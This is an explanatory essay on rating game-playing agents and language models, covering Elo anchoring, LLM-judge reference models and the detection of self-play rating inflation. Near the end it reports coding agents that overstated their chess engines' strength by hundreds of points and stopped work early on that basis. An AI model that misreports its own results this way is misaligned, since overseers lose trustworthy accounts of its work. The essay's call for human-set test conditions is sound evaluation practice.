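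An ongoing competition can avoid much of this problem by treating each new version of a program as a new agent. The *Ranking Protocol* of Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a chess variant in which players cannot see their opponent's pieces directly, does this and bases ratings on all ranked games. The server schedules up to 40 games per pair without delay and then one per hour, alternating colours. A bot appears on the leaderboard after ten games, and its displayed rating is lowered by a fifth of its confidence bound. The hourly limit prevents a few pairs from dominating quickly, but two bots that stayed connected for a week could still add 168 games against each other.

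### How K changes the Generals.io result

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows how much can depend on K. Generals.io is an online strategy game where players expand their territory and try to capture the opponent's base while most of the map is hidden. The researchers entered one frozen agent on the public ladder for two months. They collected all 173,776 usable ranked games from that period, started every player at 1,500, and ran Elo once through the games in chronological order.

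The reported lead is the agent's final rating minus the highest final rating among 14,613 other players. That group excludes three named bots but may include others. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resampled the 62 days of play 20,000 times. Each time, they recalculated all the ratings and identified the strongest rival again, so the rival could differ between resamples. The lower bound is the value that the lead exceeded in 95% of the resamples.

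| K | Games a rating reflects, approximately | Agent's lead | 95% lower bound | Resamples with no lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | +154.4 | +66.4 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 20 | +136.8 | −6.6 | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | +155.6 | −101.6 | 25% |

The agent comes first at every K, and its lead barely changes. The lower bound falls by 168 points because a higher K makes every rating noisier, and the highest of thousands of noisy ratings often belongs to a player who has recently done unusually well. At K = 20, limiting the rivals to the 571 players with at least 100 games raises the bound to +17.0. No such limit made the bound positive at K = 40.

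Straka and colleagues point out that FIDE uses K = 10 for established players rated 2,400 or above. A low K also suits a frozen agent with 1,147 games, because at K = 40 nearly all of those games have almost no effect on its rating. Still, it matters that the paper reports results for all three values of K, because the conclusion depends on the choice and the K = 10 result alone wouldn't show that.

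Head-to-head results don't depend on K. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated humans. By the formula above, that is a lead of 180 points with a standard error of 25. Against the other, shimatetsu, it won 32 and lost 18, a lead of 100 points with a standard error of 51. The first result is decisive, but the second is only just distinguishable from an even match. Neither shows how the agent would do against other players.

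### What a win-loss record leaves out

All these ratings first reduce each game to a win, a draw or a loss, or to a finishing order. Suppose A beats B by 3,600 points to 3,500 in six games out of ten and loses the other four by 1,000 to 5,000. A's rating is 70 points higher, but B averages 4,100 points per game and A only 2,560. A is better if the aim is to win games, but B is better if the points represent money.

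Ignoring margins can also make ratings less precise. If margins follow a bell curve with a known spread and the agents are evenly matched, an evaluator who keeps only wins and losses needs about 57% more games to estimate the average margin equally well. But margins can mislead when a few enormous results dominate the average, or when a losing player sensibly gambles, which Graepel and Herbrich give as a reason to ignore them.

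*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) is a benchmark based on a card game of auctions and bluffing. Seven language models and three simple rule-based programs played in groups of four. A player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of those sets, so scores vary widely.

| Agent | TrueSkill mean (± three standard deviations) | Games won | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
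| TrackerAgent (rule-based) | 28.7 ± 3.6 | 53.6% | 3,550 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 ± 2.9 | 44.9% | 3,930 |

Müller and Müller attribute the reversal to TrueSkill's rewarding finishing ahead of others. TrackerAgent won more often, while Gemini scored well even in some games where it came second, and TrueSkill gives no credit for a close second. But the intervals overlap heavily, and Müller and Müller call the two essentially tied.

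The schedule is another possible explanation. Of the 98 games behind these figures, TrackerAgent played only in the 28 that matched one language model against the three programs. Gemini played in four of those, and its other games were against other language models. The win rates and median scores of TrackerAgent and Gemini therefore come from mostly different opponents, and relatively few games connect the ratings of the programs to those of the language models.

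The way a match result is measured should suit the claim being made. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate chess by wins, draws and losses, but report poker as the average number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands. A poker player can win most hands and still lose money, which a count of hands won would not show. Evaluators who store the raw score of every game, along with the seats and seeds, can calculate either kind of result later.

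## Anchoring a rating scale to reference points

A connected set of matches fixes the rating differences between agents, but the same constant can still be added to every rating without changing those differences. To make ratings comparable across years or with another list, an evaluator must tie the scale to a reference point with a known value. Common choices are one frozen agent, the average of a group of frozen agents, a series of engines with known ratings, a pool of human players, and perfect play.

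### One frozen agent

The simplest procedure is to include a program that won't change, look up or choose a rating for it, and shift all the ratings by the same amount until the program has that rating. DeepMind did this for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament for each game, played at one second per move, between successive versions of AlphaZero and one outside program. The outside program was Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. The researchers fitted ratings to the results and set each outside program's rating to a publicly available value.

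On this scale, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, Elmo after less than two and AlphaGo Lee after eight. These times don't depend on the published ratings. If Stockfish's published rating were 200 points too high, AlphaZero's whole curve would also be 200 points too high and would cross Stockfish's line at the same hour. The published rating matters only when comparing AlphaZero with players rated elsewhere.

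A published Stockfish rating applies to the program on the hardware and at the time limit used for that rating list. Silver and colleagues ran Stockfish with 64 processor threads and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. The gap between AlphaZero and its anchor therefore depends on the time limit. Freezing an agent means fixing its hardware and settings as well as its program.

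An anchor also doesn't determine how much difference in skill a point represents. In 100 chess games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 points. In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew two and lost eight, a score of 91%, or a lead of about 400 points. These figures don't show that AlphaZero was four times as far ahead in shogi. Silver and colleagues note that draws are so common in high-level chess that they compress its Elo scale compared with shogi or Go.

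Their printed formula uses powers of e where the usual Elo formula uses powers of 10. Taken literally, it would give an agent with a 400-point lead an expected score of 73% instead of 91%. This is probably a notation error, but if two lists did use different formulas, they could share an anchor and still disagree about every other agent's rating.

Finally, fixing one agent's rating does not stop the others' ratings from changing, as the earlier example of A, B and C showed. The 2026 paper on KLENT, a method for training game-playing agents, also warns of this.

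### The mean of a frozen cohort

With a single anchor, a new agent that is unusually good at beating it can shift every rating on the list. Fixing the average rating of several frozen agents reduces that effect. Plomecka and colleagues use this method in their ten-game study of Game Arena, and they publish enough detail to show what it can and cannot do.

Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, bargaining and Dark Hex (a connection game in which the opponent's stones are hidden) involve private information. In the last two, Word Association and Coin Game, each team is two copies of the same model. The first release covered 23 models and 64,251 matches. By November 11, 2026, the study had grown to 39 models and 147,015 matches. Not every model played every game, and only 28 played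 poker.

The scheduler works on one game at a time. Each pair of models starts with a target, which in most games is 20 matches in each seat order. (It is 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 in poker.) About every four minutes the scheduler looks at the results so far, fits a Bradley-Terry model and calculates

q = Φ(|d| / √V),

where d is the fitted difference between the two models, V is the approximate variance of that difference, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the bell curve. The result is a rough confidence that the model in front really is the better one. While q is 0.95 or less, the pair keeps its full target. Above that, the scheduler keeps only the fraction

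1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³.

A pair with a target of 100 matches keeps 78 at q = 0.98 and 48 at q = 0.99. A new model has no results, so it starts with the full target against every opponent. Pairs within 40 points used 96% of their allowance, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. The study needed 61.7% fewer matches than the full targets would have required, at a cost of $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. The saving is slightly overstated for the two team games, where the scheduler mistakenly counted each match four times.

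Plomecka and colleagues produced the ratings by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games, weighting the matches so that each game counted equally. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the matches 500 times.

They also tested the scheduler on a complete chess tournament in which 18 models had played 6,120 games. The scheduler used only 1,462 of those games on average and put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly matched the order for 97.9% of pairs. But the scheduler's ratings were no closer to the full tournament's, with a typical error of 36 points compared with 34 for the even spread. The scheduler is designed to rank models, but a scale used to compare ratings across releases also needs accurate gaps between them.

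In the first release, the scale was anchored to the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rating of zero. This anchor could not be reused in the second release because Sonnet 4.5 was one of the eight models retested with an updated harness (the software that presents the games). Its rating rose by 95 points, and GPT-6 Luna became the weakest model. Plomecka and colleagues instead held the average rating of the 15 unchanged submissions at its first-release value, 165.49.

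Other anchors would have told quite different stories about the same matches:

| What stays fixed in the second release | GPT-5.5 | Change since first release | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 unchanged models, at 165.5 | 283.6 | −27.0 | 424.1 |
| GPT-5.5, at 310.6 | 310.6 | 0 | 451.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, at 62.2 | 264.4 | −46.2 | 404.9 |
| Weakest model, at 0 | 205.8 | −104.8 | 346.3 |

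Only the first row is published; the others come from adding a constant to every second-release rating. Carbon leads GPT-5.5 by 140.5 points in all four rows. But Carbon's rating differs by 46 points depending on which of two unchanged models is the anchor, while its published 95% interval is only 15 points wide. The interval accounts for chance in the match results but not the choice of anchor.

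Setting the weakest model to zero is the worst of these methods, because the weakest model is not always the same one. Plomecka and colleagues still use it in their separate tables for each game. The model at zero is Sonnet 4.5 in chess and Gemini 4 Carbon in Dots and Boxes, where Gemini came last despite leading overall. The weakest model is also hard to rate precisely, since it has few close opponents. In chess, its 95% interval is 189 points wide, compared with 79 for the top model.

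A cohort also loses members over time. Three of the 15 unchanged models (o3, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.20 Reasoning) were retired in early October 2026, and Carbon, which arrived later, never played them. If enough members leave, the scale will depend on old matches between models that nobody can run. It is safest to start a second cohort while most of the first can still play against it.

### Why GPT-5.5 lost 27 points

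GPT-5.5 is one of the 15 unchanged submissions, so an update to its own harness cannot explain the fall. But 16 newcomers had joined its opponents, and the eight retested models had gained between 21 and 101 points. Plomecka and colleagues do not say how much each change contributed to the fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals for the two releases (302 to 319, and 277 to 290) do not overlap.

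If the Bradley-Terry model fitted the results exactly, neither change should have mattered. GPT-5.5 would have lost more often to the stronger opponents, but those opponents would also have had higher ratings, and the two effects would have cancelled out. A fall of this size therefore suggests that a single rating per model doesn't describe these matches exactly.

Because the cohort's average rating is held fixed, a fall in one rating must be balanced by rises in others. GPT-5.6 Sol fell by 21.5 points and GPT-5.4 by 11.4, while o3 and GPT-5.2 rose by 12.7 each and GPT-5.4 mini by 19.2. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 248 points to 202. An anchor could not have prevented this narrowing, because it moves every rating by the same amount. Only two of the 105 pairs changed order.

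An experiment in the study's appendix suggests how such a squeeze can happen. Plomecka and colleagues removed each model in turn and simulated its return, drawing match results from the fitted ratings for each game. The three highest-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their full-data ratings. Across all 39 models, the final rating was roughly 0.76 times the full-data rating plus 44, so models above about 183 tended to drop and models below it tended to rise. Chance in the simulated results did not cause this pattern, since replacing them with expected scores changed no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points.

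The schedule pulled the simulated ratings toward the middle. Two models can be far apart in one game and close, or in the opposite order, in another. The average gap between a model and an opponent was 235 points within a single game but only 92 on the combined scale. The combined rating is a compromise between the games that depends on how many of a model's matches are close and how many are lopsided. The simulated scheduler usually stopped scheduling very lopsided pairings after two matches, while the live one had played about seven, so close matches had more weight in the simulation.

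Something similar may have happened to GPT-5.5, since the strong models in the cohort mostly fell and the weakest one rose. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it simulated newcomers and GPT-5.5 was not one. Someone could narrow the question down by using the stored matches to refit the ratings without the 16 newcomers, then again without the eight updated models, and seeing how much of the 27 points came back each time.

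### Engine ladders and human-equivalent ratings

People who read that a language model plays chess at 1,700 usually assume that it plays like a person rated 1,700. A rating with that meaning must be anchored to the human scale. The direct way to do this is to have the agent play rated people in a human pool. This is slow, and the pool changes as players improve, newcomers arrive, and regular opponents learn a frozen agent's habits. Reports of a human rating should therefore name the pool and give the date.

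The cheaper way is a ladder, a set of engine settings with known ratings spread over a wide range. *LLM CHESS*, for example, fits one rating to a model's total score, but a total can hide disagreement between the rungs. Suppose a model plays 100 games against each of three engines and scores 126 points out of 300:

| Engine's rating | Score expected of a player rated 1,300 | Model's score | Rating implied by this engine alone |
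|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 70% | 1,147 |
| 1,400 | 36% | 45% | 1,365 |
| 1,800 | 5% | 11% | 1,437 |

The fit gives 1,300, because a player with that rating would also be expected to score about 126. Results against the lowest engine alone give 1,147, and results against the highest give 1,437. The model loses to weak engines too often and beats strong ones too often for any single rating to fit. It may forfeit some games through illegal moves regardless of its opponent, or the engines may imitate weak play by inserting blunders that a weak human player would not make. Readers can see this mismatch if the evaluator publishes the rating from each rung alongside the combined figure.

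A ladder also has a limited range, as the earlier comparison of 24 chess engines showed. A model that loses every game gets only an upper limit on its rating, and one that wins every game gets only a lower limit.

A rating can also look human-equivalent by accident. In the Game Arena chess table, Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,648 points, which would suit a decent club player, but the number is only its distance from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One could try to convert it to a human rating using o3, which has 931 points in that table. Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1,686 for o3 in August 2025. Adding the difference of 755 to every model's score would put Carbon at about 2,403, not far below the 2,500 that a grandmaster needs.

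This calculation is easy but unreliable, because it depends on one estimate for one model, made more than a year earlier under conditions that may have differed. It also assumes that a 700-point gap between language models corresponds to a 700-point gap between people. Checking that assumption would require at least two models in the table with well-measured human ratings, preferably far apart. If the two models were 700 points apart in the table but 400 apart in human ratings, the conversion would be wrong even if its zero point were correct.

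### Perfect play as zero

Perfect play is the one anchor that can't improve or go out of date. Jones (2021) used it in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* to rate agents at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero. Apart from measurement error, every other agent is rated zero or below.

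Jones trained about 200 models with a version of AlphaZero on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies during training to get 2,800 agents. Each pair of agents played 1,024 games, half with each colour. Only the strongest agents played MoHex, over 128 games. They performed as well as MoHex, which fixed every agent's position on the rating scale.

Setting zero at perfect play gives it the same meaning on every board. An agent trained for 5×5 never plays one trained for 9×9, so no ordinary set of matches could connect their ratings. Using the shared zero, Jones compared the boards and found that the computing power needed to reach perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step in board size. A rating of −50 means an expected score of 43% against a perfect player. The fastest agent to reach −50 on the 9×9 board took about three hours on a single graphics card.

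The ratings' position on the scale is still an estimate. If one agent's 128 games against MoHex had been the only link, the standard error would have been about 31 points for an even score, and any error would have shifted every rating on that board by the same amount. Jones also had to stop at 9×9 because MoHex couldn't play perfectly on larger boards.

Weak agents pose a different problem because they almost always lose to a perfect one. Jones puts random play about 2,000 points below perfect play on the 9×9 board, which is odds of 100,000 to 1 by the Elo formula. (Jones gives one win in a million games, which would need a gap of 2,400 points.) Measuring such an agent directly against a perfect one would take millions of games.

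Jones tried a smaller version of the direct method, with 64,000 games between each agent and one top-rated agent. An agent rated 2,000 points lower would be expected to win less than one of those games. The resulting curves were noisier but had a similar shape, and Jones concluded that non-transitivity did not cause the main findings. That seems right for the shape of the curves, but the size of the effect was less stable. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 510 points when all the agents played each other and about 600 when they each played the top agent.

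### How errors add up along a chain

The usual way to connect distant agents is through others in between. Suppose five links separate an agent from its anchor, and at each link the stronger agent scores 75% over 400 games. By the earlier formula, the standard error of one link is

173.7 / √(400 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 20 points.

The errors in the five links are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the whole chain is 20 × √5, or about 45 points. Each link spans about 191 points, which puts the agent 954 points from its anchor, with a 95% interval of roughly 870 to 1,040.

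The evaluator could skip the middle agents and play the two end agents against each other, but at this distance the weaker one is expected to win only one game in 244. Even if the evaluator played all 2,000 games between those two, the standard error would be about 61 points, compared with 45 for the chain.

The chain's advantage depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right at every link. Suppose each measured gap is 10 points too large, perhaps because each agent has learned the particular weaknesses of the one below it. Over five links, the total gap is then 50 points too large. Playing four times as many games would cut the random error from 45 points to about 22 but would not reduce this 50-point error, so the published interval would narrow around the wrong value.

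A second anchor at the far end of the chain can reveal this. If the chain puts the two ends 954 points apart and reliable outside ratings put them 800 apart, the discrepancy of 154 is more than three times the chain's standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. With only one anchor, there would be no outside measurement of the gap, and the discrepancy would go unnoticed.

### When two anchors disagree

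Real discrepancies can be much larger. Researchers studying attacks on the Go program KataGo estimated AlphaZero's strength at Go as 3,813 Elo using one anchor and 3,174 using another. A player 639 points ahead of an opponent should score about 97.5% against it, so the two estimates imply very different levels of play.

Random error is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. If each estimate had come through a chain like the one above, with a standard error of 45 points, the standard error of their difference would be about 63 points, and the gap of 639 points is about ten times that. The cause is more likely to be systematic. A reference program may have run with different settings from those it had when it was rated, points may differ in size between the scales, or a chain may have linked programs whose styles suit each other badly.

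It is better to publish both figures, 3,174 and 3,813, and say which comparison each depends on than to average them, because neither anchor supports the average of 3,494. A claim that holds at both figures isn't affected by the disagreement between them, but one that needs the higher figure isn't established.

### Choosing a reference model for an LLM judge

The choice of anchor matters just as much when a language model acts as the judge. To save money, evaluators often have the judge compare each candidate's answers only with those of a single reference model. With 40 models, this takes 39 pairings instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair. A 2026 study of reference models for LLM judges found that middling models make better anchors than the more obvious choices, which are the best model available or a weak, familiar baseline.

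Candidates are harder to tell apart when the reference is much stronger than they are. Suppose two candidates are 100 Elo points apart and each is compared with the reference on 500 prompts. If the reference is rated halfway between them, they are expected to win 57% and 43% of their comparisons. That difference of 14 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so they are easy to tell apart. If the reference is instead 600 points above that midpoint, they are expected to win 4.0% and 2.3%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which is only about one and a half times its standard error.

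The strong reference would need more than eight times as many prompts to separate the two candidates equally well. A reference 600 points too weak has the same problem, because both candidates beat it nearly every time. In both cases, most of the judge's verdicts are predictable. A model from the middle of the field is close enough in strength to most candidates that either could win a comparison.

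A reference in the middle of the range can still be atypical. If it writes unusually long answers and the judge favors long answers, candidates that also write long answers will do better against it than the others, and the ranking will partly measure length. Using two or three mid-range references with different styles would expose the problem, as several rungs of a chess ladder do.

As models improve, a reference that was average last year may lose to nearly every new model this year, so evaluators have to replace it from time to time. They can keep the scale connected by having the judge compare the old and new references directly, and by scoring some candidates against both before dropping the old one. Each replacement adds its own error to comparisons between scores from before and after it.

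## Detecting rating inflation in self-play

A developer who trains an agent by self-play often has only the agent's earlier versions to measure it against. Rating inflation occurs when the agent's rating climbs, sometimes for months, while its performance against outside opponents or standards improves more slowly or not at all. It can come from promoting candidates that won by luck, from adding up gains measured only against the previous version, from the agent learning to exploit its own habits, or from rating points entering or leaving the pool. A check that detects one of these causes can miss the others.

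### Lucky promotions

Many self-play programs include a step called gating. After each round of training, the new network plays a match against the current best one and replaces it only if its score reaches a threshold, such as 55% over 400 games.

Suppose the candidate is exactly as strong as the current best and there are no draws. Its number of wins will vary around 200 with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. It needs 220 wins, two standard deviations above the average, and it has a 2.6% chance of getting them, or about one in forty. If the developer then calculates the new rating from the same match, a score of 55% adds

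173.7 × ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points.

That is the minimum a promotion can add. Some lucky candidates win more than 220 games, so the average false gain is about 41 points. A developer who tries 200 candidates that are no stronger than the current agent can expect about five promotions, which together add about 200 points to the rating.

Gating exaggerates real improvements too. A candidate that is truly 20 points stronger passes about one time in five, and when it does, the match shows an average gain of 44 points. The unlucky matches that would have balanced this out end in rejection and never reach the rating list. (A company that privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score benefits in the same way.)

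Using separate games to choose a network and to rate it removes this inflation. If the promoted network plays a second match of 400 games, and only that match counts toward its rating, the expected gain for an equal candidate is zero. Gating may still be a sensible way to steer training.

### Gains that do not add up

Adding up each version's gain over the previous one can overstate total progress, even when win rates are measured perfectly. Suppose each of ten successive versions scores 60% against the one before, a gain of about 70 Elo points. The newest version then appears 704 points stronger than the starting version and should score 98% against it. If it actually scores 85%, the direct gap is only about 300 points. Self-play is prone to this error, described earlier, because each version trains against its predecessor. In the extreme case, versions beat each other in a cycle, so each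 can beat the last without any overall progress.

A match between the newest version and a much older one can test for rating inflation with little compute. If the ratings imply a 98% win rate but the newest version wins only 85% of 400 games, the shortfall is about 50 wins, far more than chance would produce.

### A Go program's two rating curves

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run in which rating inflation is easy to see. Leela Zero is an open-source Go program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The researchers trained a variant on a 9×9 board to maximise its points margin instead of its chance of winning. Each cycle consisted of 2,000 self-play games, a round of training and a 400-game gating match with a 55% threshold.

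They gave the first network, which played at random, a rating of zero and rated its successors using only the gating matches. They call these ratings "uncalibrated" and say that the method "clearly yields a positive bias". To get a steadier scale, they used frozen networks from SAI, a version of Leela Zero that Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) introduced in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*.

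| Generation | Uncalibrated rating | Rough rating on the SAI scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,086 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 2,751 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 3,709 | 2,260 |
| 48 | 4,425 | 2,720 |
| 56 | 4,720 | 2,950 |

The last figure on the SAI scale has the best support. The strongest network scored 92.5% against an SAI network rated about 2,500, 48% against one rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. Most of the earlier figures are evenly spaced, so they look like interpolations. Pasqualini and colleagues used them only to choose informative pairings for a fuller calibration, in which 14 of their networks played 32 from SAI. Still, the gap between the two columns grows from 86 points to 1,770, far too much for rough interpolation to explain.

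The uncalibrated rating looks especially suspicious at the end of the run. The researchers enlarged the network at generation 50, after 908,000 self-play games, and the calibrated ratings showed no relevant improvement afterwards. Yet the uncalibrated rating rose by 146 points from generation 52 to generation 56. That is about 37 points per promotion, barely more than the minimum a promotion can add.

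About 246 more cycles followed the enlargement. If every candidate in those cycles had been exactly as strong as the current best, about six would have passed by luck, and the generation number rose by at least six. Luck alone could therefore account for all of those promotions, though some of the late networks may still have been better. The gating games used no random moves, so some may have been close to repeats, which would make lucky promotions more common.

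Luck could also have prolonged the training. The researchers had decided to stop after 40 cycles without a promotion, but even if every candidate were only as strong as the current program, there would be a 64% chance that at least one in 40 would pass and restart the count. The finished program lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, one of the paper's authors.

### Learning to beat one's own habits

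Comparing a new agent with all its ancestors, instead of only the latest, removes some of these errors. But the ancestors share a training history, and an agent that has learned to exploit their common weaknesses will beat them all.

Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, compared ratings calculated during training with the results of a tournament held afterwards. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on small boards with four different training targets. One trained the network only to predict the winner, another only to predict good moves, and the other two combined both. In 6×6 Othello, the training ratings rose much faster for the combined targets. But when the final agents from eight runs of each target played a round robin, together with a random player, the agents trained only to predict the winner ranked highest.

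Agents with different targets never played each other during training, so their rating curves had no common scale. Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to "self-play bias" and recommend judging final agents by a tournament. A tournament makes each agent face opponents that play differently, although all of them could still share a weakness.

A solved game allows a stricter check, because the right moves are known. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the best move by writing the size of each heap in binary. If every binary place contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, at least one move makes the number of ones in every place even, and that move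 wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the first four have an even number of ones in every place, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

Zhou and Riis started each new agent at 1,000 Elo points and had it play all its stored predecessors. They separately tested the agent's policy network, which suggests moves, and its value network, which estimates who is winning. The table below shows their results for three board sizes, plus a last column calculated from the rules of Nim.

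| Heaps | Self-play Elo | Policy network's top move | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "the player to move wins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rose quickly | Much better than random | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | Rose more slowly | Smaller advantage | Just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | Rose, then nearly flat after about 420 iterations | Close to random | About 50% | 93.6% |

In seven-heap Nim, the agents became better at beating their predecessors while their networks remained about as accurate as guessing. A developer who saw only the Elo curve would have concluded that the agent had learned a good deal about Nim before its progress levelled off.

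The last column shows that results against the fixed standard also need careful interpretation. Most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, only 384 of the 3,840 possible positions are losses, so a network that always answered "win" would be right 90% of the time. Zhou and Riis evaluated every five-heap position, so the value network's 90% accuracy is weak evidence that it learned the rule. (They sampled positions at random for the larger boards, and the last column is calculated as if all positions were equally likely.) The policy results are more informative. When the researchers replaced the five-heap networks with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same, the agent chose the best move about twice as often.

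These tests were arguably unfair to the agents, because they measured the networks without the search that an agent uses in play, and on positions that an agent might never reach. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. An agent can be a champion without being an expert if it steers games toward positions it plays well.

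But the seven-heap agent misjudged even the starting position. After more than four million simulated lines of play, its search had given 1.2% of its visits to one winning move and 0.7% to another, when an even spread over the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%. The five-heap agent found the right opening move but made mistakes in other positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, for example, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The policy network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and four million simulations didn't correct the mistake.

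Few games are solved like Nim, but some have at least one known answer. On a 7×7 Go board, for example, perfect play gives a draw when White receives nine bonus points. Morandin and colleagues' network estimated the expected margin from the empty board, so they could check its estimate against nine.

### Chess engines that rated themselves

Developers increasingly let the agent do the evaluation as well. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Mathieu Acher and Jean-Marc Jézéquel had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. These included mainstream languages such as Rust, but also COBOL, an old business language, and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The researchers gave the agents no chess knowledge or design advice.

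Without being asked, the agents wrote tests, played games against their own engines and estimated their strength. Some of the tests had exact answers. For example, the number of legal move sequences from a position to a given depth can be checked against published values. Elo estimates can't be checked this way, so Acher and Jézéquel rated the engines again under common conditions, in the two ways described earlier.

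The agents' own estimates were between roughly 200 and 1,078 points above the external ratings. An engine with the largest error would score about one point in 500 games against an opponent whose true rating equaled the engine's estimate of itself.

Acher and Jézéquel blame the agents' test setup. The agents played too few games against each opponent for the estimate to settle, and allowed too little time per game for the engines to search to a reliable depth. They then used these estimates to decide whether a change had helped and when to stop working, so they tended to declare success too early.

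Playing too few games can't be the whole explanation, because it should produce underestimates as often as overestimates. Ten games against an equal opponent also give a standard error of only about 110 points, and the worst estimate was off by nearly ten times that. Short time limits may explain more, since a reference engine can be much weaker than its published rating when it has to move almost instantly. An agent that tests after every change and stops when the rating looks good is also selecting lucky results, much as gating does. The study was observational, so we can't tell from it how much each factor contributed.

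Whoever builds an engine shouldn't choose the conditions of the test that rates it. An agent can run the games, but a person should choose the opponents and set the number of games and the time limit beforehand.

### Testing every checkpoint against a frozen panel

A developer can catch most of this inflation by testing saved versions, or checkpoints, against opponents that training does not change:

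1. Choose a panel covering a wide range of strength, with early checkpoints, agents from separate training runs and at least one unrelated opponent. Freeze their programs, settings and time limits.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, including candidates that failed to win promotion.
3. Play every checkpoint against every panel member, with the same number of games per pair and equal turns in each seat. Leave the gating games out.
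4. Publish the full table of win rates, and only then fit a rating to summarise it.

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) followed much of this procedure with agents that learned badminton in a physics simulation. The panel had 30 checkpoints, one for every 200,000 training steps up to six million. Each tested checkpoint played 200 rallies against each panel member, so testing another takes 6,000 rallies.

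The resulting win-rate matrix has a row for each tested checkpoint and a column for each opponent. If training brought steady progress, the win rates would rise from row to row in every column. Later checkpoints in Ding's matrix usually beat earlier ones, but in some patches they did not, which suggests that some agents did well against recent opponents but remained vulnerable to an older style. A single rating per checkpoint would have hidden these patches by averaging over them. Ding fitted Bradley-Terry ratings only to summarise the matrix.

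Individual cells can be misleading because a win rate near 50%, measured over 200 rallies, has a 95% interval of about seven percentage points either way. In a row of 30 cells, one or two will fall outside that range by chance. A weakness that appears against several neighbouring opponents is better evidence than a low win rate in one cell.

Ding also used the panel to compare two ways of training. Agents that trained mainly against their most recent versions stopped improving after about three million steps, while agents that trained against a wider range of earlier versions kept improving until five or six million. The difference held on average over five independent runs, though individual runs varied.

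But every panel member came from the same training program, so the matrix might not reveal habits that they all shared. Ding's comparison with 4,055 professional rallies gives some reason for concern, because the simulated rallies were shorter and the agents aimed more often at the narrow areas near the sidelines. Ding suggests that one possible reason for the short rallies is that the agents exploited the simulator. Matches against an unrelated opponent would help show whether such habits work against players trained differently.

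A frozen panel also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers keep choosing the checkpoint that does best against it, they will select for luck again, and the agents may specialize in beating those 30 opponents. It helps to reserve a few opponents for the final rating only.

### Points entering and leaving a pool

Ratings can also drift because of who joins and who quits, even when every match is scored correctly. Suppose ten players average 1,500 points and every game transfers points from loser to winner. Ten weaker newcomers arrive one after another at 1,500, and each loses 100 points before leaving. The original ten gain those 1,000 points and now average 1,600 without having improved. Newcomers who gain points before leaving lower the remaining players' average.

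Ratings can also inflate on a self-play ladder if every new version starts with a standard rating and the developer deletes the weak ones. If a frozen agent stays in the pool and its rating gradually rises, points are probably accumulating. Fitting ratings to all the stored results at once avoids this problem because agents don't carry points from one game to the next.

Inflation is much harder to establish in human chess because there are no frozen players to compare against. Players also disagree about what a constant scale would mean. *Understanding Distributions of Performance* (Haworth, Regan and Macieja, 2011) describes a common view that a rating of 2700 now represents weaker play than it used to. It also describes another view, that 2700 should mark the best few players. On the second view, a growing number of players above 2700 is inflation even if all of them play as well as earlier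 players with that rating.

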